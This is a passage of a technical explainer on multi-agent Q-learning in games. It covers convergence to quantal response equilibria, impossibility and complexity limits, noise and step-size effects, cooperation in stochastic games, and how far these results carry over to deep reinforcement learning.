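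In the ring game, the cycle pays much better than the equilibrium:

| Low-T limit of the ring game | Probability of first action | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
| QRE | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Everyone always plays the cycle's average strategy | 0.418 | 0.730 |
| The cycle itself | 0.418 on average | 1.000 |

Average play does not reach the equilibrium here, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

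The paper's experiments used this ring game and a three-agent network version of Shapley's game. In both, raising T turned cycles into convergence and lowered total payoff, and payoffs were higher on paths that took longer to settle. In the ring game, the loss must come from the cycling stopping, since the payoff at the QRE rises with T when the two mismatching payoffs differ. The paper also tested 35 random games with five actions per agent and five or seven agents. Total payoff fell on average as T rose, though not in every game. In these random games, the experiments don't separate the effect of convergence from that of more random choices.

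### Agents that don't use the others' payoffs

Q-learning does not converge in every game. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no rule in a large class of uncoupled learning rules reaches the Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if the change in an agent's strategy depends only on everyone's current strategies and the agent's own payoffs. The Q-learning dynamics, the replicator equation and the logit dynamic are all uncoupled. The theorem covers smooth differential equations and requires the equilibrium to be stable in the linearised dynamics.

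One of the proofs uses a game introduced by Jordan, in which three agents each try to mismatch the next. Agent i earns aᵢ for playing heads against tails, 1 for playing tails against heads, and nothing for a match. If every aᵢ is 1, each agent plays heads with probability 1/2 at the Nash equilibrium.

If a₃ rises to 1.22, agent 1 must play heads with probability 0.55 to keep agent 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at 0.5. A rule that reaches Nash equilibria must leave agent 1 at rest at this new equilibrium. Agent 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest at the same point in the original game.

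The same holds for each agent and for any probability near 1/2. In the original game, an agent that alone deviates slightly from the equilibrium therefore does not correct the deviation. The diagonal entries of the linearised system are all zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts, which contradicts stability.

The theorem applies to Nash equilibria but not to QRE at positive T. An exploring agent that is indifferent between its actions moves back towards an even choice, which makes its diagonal entry −α instead of zero. At T = 0.6, exploration is high enough to guarantee convergence in both versions of Jordan's game. But with a₃ = 1.22, the agents settle at probabilities of 0.520, 0.477 and 0.528 instead of the Nash equilibrium's 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5.

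Hart and Mas-Colell's other proof uses two agents, each with a continuum of strategies and a unique best response to every strategy of the other. The entropy-adjusted game also has unique best responses, so that property alone does not guarantee that an uncoupled rule can converge in every game. But the payoffs in their proof are not rewards plus entropy, so the theorem does not settle whether some uncoupled rule could reach a QRE in every game at low T.

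Rules with more memory or randomness can avoid the restriction. Hart and Mas-Colell report in the abstract of *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that agents who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with certainty in the long run, if one exists. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes uncoupled rules that have additional internal variables and converge to mixed equilibria. Q-values are not additional variables in this sense, because a softmax learner's strategy already determines the differences between them.

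### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, let the rule depend on everybody's payoffs. They require a continuous, deterministic rule under which every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. There must also be a Lyapunov function that falls everywhere else and has the same value at all equilibria in a connected set. They prove that no rule meets these requirements in a game due to Kohlberg and Mertens. Both agents have the same payoff matrix:

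| Own action | Other plays first | Other plays second | Other plays third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The game's Nash equilibria form a closed loop with six straight sides. If a rule met the requirements, it would carry the whole strategy space into a thin tube around this loop. The strategy space is solid but the tube has a hole, and a continuous flow that leaves the loop in place cannot create one. Some starting points must therefore fail to reach the loop.

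This result also concerns only Nash equilibrium. At positive T, most of the equilibria on the loop are not rest points of the Q-learning dynamics. If T exceeds 0.75, the exploration condition discussed earlier guarantees that Q-learners settle at a unique QRE in this same game.

An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), extends the theorem to approximate equilibria, where a player could gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The extension also covers games near the original one, so it is not limited to exceptional payoff tables. But it requires the long-run outcomes to include every approximate equilibrium, so a rule that always ends at one low-T QRE would not violate it.

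In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) clarify how much the theorem excludes by pointing out that one can always pick an equilibrium and have all agents move straight towards it. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, this rule fails the 2023 definition only because some paths lead from one equilibrium on the loop towards another, and no function can decrease along such a path and still have the same value at both ends. In almost all games, equilibria are isolated, so the rule satisfies the definition, but someone has to find the equilibrium first.

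### How fast any rule can be

Finding a Nash equilibrium is a standard example of a problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), with two players who have n actions each, the problem remains as hard as any in PPAD even if we accept an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could gain up to ε by switching strategy, and ε shrinks only like one over a polynomial in n.

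This hardness limits Q-learning at low T. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and T = ε/(2 ln n), no agent at a QRE can gain more than ε/2 by deviating, so strategies close enough to a QRE form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. If Q-learners came that close within polynomially many steps in every two-player game, simulating them would find such equilibria efficiently, and P would equal PPAD. Unless P = PPAD, Q-learners at such low exploration rates must converge slowly or not at all in some games.

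Unlike the two impossibility theorems, this argument applies directly to QRE at positive T. It covers every rule whose steps are easy to compute, including rules that use all agents' payoffs, but it limits only how fast they converge. It doesn't cover high exploration rates. In two-player games with these payoffs, T > 1/2 guarantees fast convergence, but in the long run no action can then be more than about 7.4 times as likely as another.

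*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard when one player is perfectly rational and the other uses softmax. Citing earlier work, it describes the case where both players use softmax as tractable. That can't hold for all games at low T unless P = PPAD, because a QRE at low T is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

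Hardness results alone don't exclude a learning rule that converges slowly, since each step could be easy to compute while the number of steps is exponential. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists for Nash equilibrium unless P = PPAD. They prove a weaker result, that if such a rule had a Lyapunov function and both were easy to compute at every point, PPAD would equal CLS, which most researchers believe is a strictly smaller class. The entropy-adjusted potential, for example, is easy to compute from a payoff table, so this result suggests that no similar function will prove convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games. They also show that a proof of the full conjecture probably can't treat the learning rule as a black box.

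All these computational limits depend on unproved assumptions. A proof that P differs from PPAD would also prove that P differs from NP, which was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released that October included major results in complexity theory, but none that brings an answer closer, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). Efficient algorithms for PPAD, which would show that P equals PPAD, were also still unknown in June, according to *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026).

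## Which real learning agents the equations describe

The Q-learning dynamics describe a learner that updates the values of all its actions at the same rate, in very small steps and without noise. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the one action it plays each round, takes steps of a fixed size, and reacts to single random rewards rather than to averages. Each of these differences can change the path of play, and some change the long-run outcome.

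### Updating only the action just played

An agent that plays action i with probability xᵢ updates its Q-value in only that share of the rounds, so the expected change per round is

dQᵢ/dt = αxᵢ(rᵢ − Qᵢ).

Putting this into the formula that links Q-values to strategies gives

(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (α/T)[xᵢ(rᵢ − Qᵢ) − Σⱼ xⱼ²(rⱼ − Qⱼ)].

Here the level of the Q-values matters, whereas the idealised equation depends only on their differences, which the strategy determines. Raising all Q-values by the same amount leaves the strategy unchanged but alters the bracket, unless the agent plays all its actions equally often. Two agents with the same strategy can therefore learn in opposite directions. The interior rest points are still the QRE, because at a rest point each Q-value must equal the expected reward of its action.

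Suppose an agent in the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 1 and 3 has Q-values of 0 for stag and 1.10 for hare. At T = 0.5, it hunts stag with probability 0.1. If the other agent hunts stag with probability 0.8, stag is worth 3.4 and hare 3, so both Q-values are much too low. Under the idealised equation with α = 0.1, the log-odds of stag rise by 0.30 a round. For the ordinary learner, they fall by 0.27, although stag is the better action, because this learner corrects its value for hare nine times as often as its value for stag. By the time its value for hare is accurate, it hardly ever hunts stag.

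The Q-value of a rarely played action also takes a long time to recover when conditions change to favour that action. Suppose the other agent hunts stag half the time for a long period, so that the first agent's Q-values are 2.5 for stag and 3 for hare, and then starts hunting stag every round. At T = 0.1, the first agent hunts stag in only 0.7% of rounds when the change happens. With α = 0.01, the idealised equation raises the value of stag above that of hare in 41 rounds, while the equation for the ordinary learner takes about 1,100.

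### Frequency-adjusted Q-learning

Dividing each step by the probability of the action just played removes this bias. Leslie (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in games*, credits this correction to the economists Fudenberg and Levine and uses it in an algorithm called individual Q-learning.

The correction fails for very rare actions. If α = 0.1 and xᵢ = 0.01, the step is 10, and a reward of 4 would move a Q-value of 2.5 to 17.5. Kaisers and Tuyls therefore put a cap on the step in the version they published in 2010 as frequency-adjusted Q-learning. Their agents use a step of

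α · min(β/xᵢ, 1),

where β is a small constant. Actions with a probability of at least β all learn at the expected rate αβ, as the differential equation requires. Rarer actions learn at rate αxᵢ, like those of an ordinary learner. In experiments with two-agent, two-action games, Kaisers and Tuyls found that ordinary Q-learners strayed from the predicted paths and that the adjusted learners did not.

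A designer can make β small enough that the cap never matters in the long run, but how much this slows learning depends on T. In the stag hunt at T = 0.5, every action's long-run probability is at least 0.018, so β = 0.01 is small enough. At T = 0.1 the lower limit is about two in a billion, and with β that small, learning at rate αβ would take far too long. Leslie instead reduces the scheduled step to the smallest action probability whenever the step exceeds it. He reports that his simulations had no trouble even without this precaution.

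The adjusted learner's speed also makes its estimates noisier, because it reacts more strongly to the same few observations. Suppose the agent hunts stag in 5% of rounds against an opponent that does so half the time, and α = 0.01. An ordinary learner's estimate for stag fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.11. The adjusted learner takes steps of 0.2, and its estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is as large as the payoff difference between stag and hare.

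### Shrinking steps

If the steps shrink over time, the noise eventually averages out. Let λₙ be the step in round n. The theory of stochastic approximation, which connects noisy step-by-step algorithms to differential equations, usually requires that

Σ λₙ = ∞ and Σ λₙ² < ∞.

If the step sizes sum to infinity, the agent can move any distance, however late in the game, so it can recover from a bad start. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the total variance of the noise stays finite. A step size of 1/n at the nth update satisfies both conditions, but a constant step size violates the second.

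The sum of the step sizes measures time in the differential equation. As learning continues, the remaining noise over any fixed interval of this time becomes negligible, and the Q-values follow the equation's solution more and more closely. If solutions from every starting point converge to a single rest point, Q-values that stay bounded also converge to it with probability 1.

Leslie applies this argument to two-player zero-sum games. As derived earlier, each player's Q-values in a two-player game come to match the payoffs against the opponent's strategy, and the strategies follow the logit dynamic. This dynamic converges in zero-sum games, and stochastic approximation extends the result to the noisy algorithm.

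Leslie and Collins's 2005 theorem covers two-player zero-sum games and two-player partnership games, in which both agents receive the same payoff. The exploration rate stays fixed, so the agents reach a QRE rather than a Nash equilibrium. The proof also needs the division by xᵢ, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary Q-learners.

The last step of the argument also applies to games with more than two players. In zero-sum networks, and in any game with enough exploration, the Lyapunov functions show that a single QRE attracts all interior play. Adjusted learners with a common schedule of shrinking steps should therefore also reach it, as long as their Q-values stay bounded.

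Shrinking step sizes make learning slow. With λₙ = 1/n, continuous time advances by only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 between round 1,000 and round 100,000. In matching pennies, a deviation takes that entire period to shrink to 1% of its size, even without noise. An agent with these step sizes would also adapt very slowly if the game changed.

Leslie tested the algorithm in Shapley's game at T = 0.1. When both players used steps of (n + 100)^(−0.9), their strategies followed a limit cycle. When one player used (n + 100)^(−0.7) instead, the strategies moved towards the QRE, consistent with the stabilising effect of unequal learning rates. The ratio of the faster player's step to the slower player's is (n + 100)^0.2. It takes about 250,000 rounds to reach 12, the ratio at which the QRE becomes stable in the linearised equations, so a shorter run could easily have missed the convergence.

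### Constant steps and cycles kept alive by noise

Many learners hold α constant so they can keep adapting. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) treats this case for a single agent whose softmax strategy changes as it learns. The paper uses softmax partly because small changes in the Q-values then cause only small changes in behaviour. With several agents, each one's random choices also disturb the others' estimates indefinitely.

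Galla (2009, *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*) measured the effect of sampling noise by letting two players observe N rounds between updates. Each player averages what every action would have earned over those rounds, so all actions are updated equally often. As N grows, the averages approach the expected rewards and the noise disappears. When N is finite, play near a stable rest point fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√N.

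In rock-paper-scissors, these fluctuations form cycles. With a memory loss of 0.01 and a choice sensitivity of 0.1, which correspond to α = 0.01 and T = 0.1, play without noise spirals into the centre. Each turn takes about 108 updates and reduces the deviation from the centre by 59%. With noise, each batch randomly pushes play away from the centre again, so play keeps rotating fairly regularly. In the linearised model, the probability of each action has a standard deviation of about 0.07 when N = 10 and 0.02 when N = 100.

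Observing ten rounds per update has roughly the same effect as updating every round with a tenth of the learning rate. The standard deviation around the QRE is proportional to √α/T, so agents that explore little (low T) need a much smaller learning rate to stay near it.

Averaging many simulations can hide such cycles. In the prisoner's dilemma, Galla found that the mean of 1,000 runs with N = 10 closely matched the deterministic curve, while single runs kept fluctuating around it. In a cyclic game, runs are at different points of the cycle at any given time, so their mean settles at the centre even if no single run does. A match between the average trajectory and the differential equation is therefore weak evidence that the equation describes an individual agent.

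Changing the algorithm does not necessarily prevent cycles caused by noise. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) examines the lagging anchor algorithm, which is designed to converge, in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. When the players had to estimate each other's strategies from samples, noise produced the same kind of cycles.

### Chaos from large steps

Large steps can prevent convergence even when there is no noise. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, study a large population that chooses between two resources, such as roads, whose costs rise with use. In suitable units, the first road costs x − b more than the second, where x is the share of drivers on it and b is the share at the Nash equilibrium. If all drivers learn in the same way, the log-odds u of the first road change each round to

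(1 − α)u − (α/T)(x − b).

This is a potential game, and the differential equation always converges. In the step-by-step version, the drivers can overshoot. For b = 1/2, the linearised map shows that the rest point is stable only if

α < 8T/(1 + 4T).

At T = 0.01, the limit is 0.077 in the road example, compared with 0.0008 in matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0. The limit falls in proportion to T in the road example and to T² in matching pennies, where even a small overshoot adds to the rotation.

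When play does not converge, its long-run behavior depends on b. Bielawski and colleagues prove that, for large enough α/T, almost all starting points lead to a two-round cycle if b lies between (1 − α)/(2 − α) and 1/(2 − α). Outside this range, play is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke, meaning that uncountably many starting points have paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate.

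For example, with α = 0.5, α/T = 35 and b = 0.4, the differential equation predicts that 40.5% of drivers will settle on the first road. In the step-by-step version, about 99% take it in one round and almost nobody does in the next. Without forgetting, the range for b is empty, so chaos appears for every b except 1/2. Faster forgetting makes the failure more predictable but does not restore convergence. When b = 1/2, it slightly lowers the largest stable value of α/T, from 8 to 8 − 4α.

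People may well learn in this range. Bielawski and colleagues cite experiments in which the fitted strength of response was often large, sometimes above ten, though what counts as large depends on the size of the payoffs.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, show how little the limiting equation reveals about large steps. They compare three models that all lead to the replicator equation as the step δ goes to zero, using a two-action congestion game in which players meet at random:

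| Model | How shares change | Behaviour at large δ |
|---|---|---|
| Biological selection | Multiply each share by 1 + δ × payoff, then rescale | Converges for every δ |
| Imitation | Copy better-paid players, in proportion to the payoff difference | Converges, becomes unstable or becomes chaotic, depending on the equilibrium |
| Exponential weights | Multiply each share by exp(δ × payoff), then rescale | Always unstable, and chaotic except in a balanced case |

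The third model is softmax learning without forgetting. The theorem in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* concerns continuous time, and the paper's discussion similarly leaves the effect of the step size to later work.

### When the situation can change

So far the agents have faced the same payoff table in every round. In a stochastic game, the payoffs depend on the current state, and the agents' actions affect the next state. Agents with memory can be modeled the same way. If two agents with two actions each condition their choices on the last pair of actions, that pair is the state, and each agent needs eight Q-values instead of two.

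The value of an action now includes future rewards:

Q(s, a) = expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state,

where γ is the discount factor. An action's value therefore depends on what everyone will do in later states, including the agent itself. In a stateless game, by contrast, an agent's own strategy does not affect what its actions earn. The proof that volume shrinks at a constant rate relied on this fact, so it no longer applies.

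Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, derive equations for agents with two parts. A critic estimates the values of actions, and an actor adjusts the strategy. The critic updates only the action just played, but it learns so much faster than the actor that its estimates catch up before the strategy changes noticeably. Each log-ratio z then follows

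dz/dt = D − ηz,

where D is the difference in value between the action and the reference action, and η is the exploration rate. One unit of time is the inverse of the actor's learning rate. The equation has the same form as the Q-learning dynamics, with long-run values in place of immediate rewards.

Without exploration, these dynamics conserve a weighted volume, so no interior rest point can attract all nearby play. Exploration subtracts η from the growth rate in every direction. A rest point is stable exactly when η exceeds the largest real part of the eigenvalues of the value feedback, which is the matrix that describes how small changes in z affect D. A small η makes volume shrink everywhere in stateless games, but it may not be enough when γ > 0, because the value feedback can then expand volume.

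One test of the equations used a version of matching pennies with two states. The first agent wins by matching in one state and by mismatching in the other, and the state switches whenever the first agent plays heads. Without exploration, simulated agents closely followed the predicted cycles at γ = 0 and the more intricate predicted paths at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.95, they followed the predicted path at first and then diverged from it, because the equations are chaotic there. With exploration (η = 0.1), the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative at every γ tested, and ten trajectories at γ = 0.95 all converged to an even choice between heads and tails.

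The close agreement required the actors to learn extremely slowly, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ compared with 10⁻² for the critics. At the actors' rate, one unit of time in the equation corresponds to ten million rounds.

### Exploration and cooperation

In the second game, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in a prosperous state. Each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 1. Any defection moves the game to a degraded state, where both agents get 0. From there, the game has a 5% chance each round of returning to the prosperous state.

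At γ = 0.9, Geng and colleagues found that a moderate amount of exploration eliminates the defecting outcome. Solving their equilibrium equations for agents with equal probabilities of cooperating in the prosperous state gives the following values:

| Exploration rate η | Stable probabilities of cooperating | Threshold between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.133 and almost 1 | 0.470 |
| 1.5 | Almost 1 | None |
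| 3 | 0.516 and 0.9996 | 0.824 |
| 5.5 | 0.506 | None |

With little exploration, agents that start out defecting keep defecting. At η = 1.5, they cooperate often enough by accident to learn that the prosperous state is worth preserving. At η = 3, agents that start below the threshold choose so randomly that the prosperous state rarely lasts, which removes most of the reward for cooperating. At η = 5.5, this happens wherever the agents start.

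In the prosperous state, cooperation has the higher long-run value once the other agent cooperates often enough, and the learners respond to that value. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defection always had the higher Q-value, and agents cooperated only through exploration.

A second study, by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, asks how much agents must care about the future to sustain cooperation. Most of its results concern Q-learners with ε-greedy choice. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent b, and each agent remembers the last round. The study identifies two stable cooperative strategies:

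| Strategy | Rule | Condition | Minimum γ if b = 5 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until someone defects, then always defect | γ > c/b | 0.20 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate after both made the same choice, otherwise defect | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.25 |

The second condition reflects what an agent gains and loses by defecting once. The agent saves c immediately, but both agents defect in the next round and each loses b − c. Afterwards they cooperate again. Grim trigger never recovers from an accidental defection, and it becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare. In the simulations, the agents reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium, because the best reply to it is either to always cooperate or to always defect, depending on γ.

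Similar thresholds apply to other settings. When people see each other's reputations with probability q, cooperating only with those in good standing is stable under a simple reputation rule if γq > c/b. In a two-state game where mutual cooperation leads to the better state and any defection leads to the worse one, agents cooperate in both states if γ exceeds c divided by the difference between the two states' benefits.

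Softmax learners with a low temperature T should have cooperative equilibria under nearly the same conditions. If each prescribed action is strictly better than the alternatives, a softmax agent already plays it almost all the time, and small changes in value hardly affect its behavior. But the study does not prove this, and its results on convergence from defection come from simulations.

In simulations of a one-shot stag hunt, agents that started with mutual defection (hunting hare) switched to cooperation sooner when they updated on smaller batches, which make the updates noisier. The rate of these switches falls exponentially with batch size. If cooperation is risk-dominant and exploration is rare, agents spend more time cooperating than defecting. Under the differential equation, they would stay at whichever equilibrium they reached first.

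Agents can also learn to choose whole strategies instead of single moves. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, gave softmax learners three options for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, or play tit-for-tat at a small cost. Each option is an ordinary action in a larger payoff table, so the stateless equations apply. Without forgetting, the agents ended up always defecting. With α = 0.01 and T = 0.1, the deterministic equations had a rest point at which all three options remained in use, and play could spiral into it. When the agents updated after every ten observations, noise turned the spiral into lasting cycles between cooperation and defection.

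### Zero-sum games with states

Leslie and Collins's theorem extends to zero-sum games with changing states if the agents learn on two time scales. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021), each agent quickly updates its Q-values for the current state and slowly updates its estimate of how much each state is worth. Because these estimates are nearly constant while the Q-values adjust, each state is like a separate matrix game, and the agents learn in it much as they would in a stateless game.

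The agents estimate the state values separately. One agent's estimate need not be exactly the negative of the other's, so the matrix games they face are only approximately zero-sum. This complicates the proof, which has to show that the mismatch disappears. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) also notes that, with softmax responses, the agents don't necessarily reach an exact Nash equilibrium, as in the stateless case.

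*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) separates the error for a finite number of rounds into three parts, which come from taking discrete steps, noise in the Q-values, and the mismatch between the agents' state values. None of these errors appears in the differential equation for a stateless zero-sum game.

### Deep multi-agent learning

Modern systems usually store strategies in neural networks instead of tables. Many of them reward entropy during training, so the theorems about the QRE may apply to them. How far the theorems apply depends on the update rule.

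The match is exact for one family of tabular methods. If an agent improves its expected reward plus η times its entropy, while a KL penalty limits how far each update moves the strategy, the log-ratios change by

Δz = α[D − ηz].

This is the Q-learning step in different notation, with T = η. The convergence theorems for zero-sum networks, potential games and high exploration apply when the game is stateless, the reward estimates are accurate and the steps are small.

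When fine-tuning language models, developers often penalise a model for moving away from a reference model instead of rewarding it for choosing evenly. Geng and colleagues point out that the entropy term is the special case in which the reference chooses all actions equally often. With a general reference, z decays towards the reference's log-ratio instead of zero. In a stateless game, this has the same effect as adding η ln πᵢ to the payoff of action i, where πᵢ is its probability under the reference. This bonus does not depend on the other agents, so it cancels out of the proof for zero-sum networks and adds a term to the potential in potential games. Both convergence theorems therefore still hold if the reference gives every action a positive probability.

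Ordinary policy gradients fit less well. Suppose a table stores a score θᵢ for each action, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent on reward plus entropy then gives

dθᵢ/dt = αxᵢ[rᵢ − T ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ(rⱼ − T ln xⱼ)].

The interior rest points are again the QRE, but the factor xᵢ has returned, so rare actions again recover slowly. With two actions, the log-odds move in the same direction as in the Q-learning dynamics, at a speed proportional to x(1 − x). The agents behave as if their learning rates changed with their strategies, which can affect stability in games with more agents or actions.

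With a neural network, even the log-ratio equation does not hold in general. The same parameters control behaviour in many states, so an update for one state also changes the strategy in others. The value estimates also contain errors that need not shrink before the strategy changes. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings, and that its algorithms can settle on poor strategies without visible signs of failure.

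Garrido-Merchán distinguishes exact reductions, where a theorem preserves the solutions, from structural analogies, where two models only share a form. Tabular entropy-regularised learning in a stateless game is a case of exact reduction. The claim that more exploration reduces cycling among deep networks that learn together rests on a structural analogy. Developers can test this plausible hypothesis by varying the entropy bonus, but they cannot work out how large the bonus must be from the exploration rates calculated for small payoff tables.
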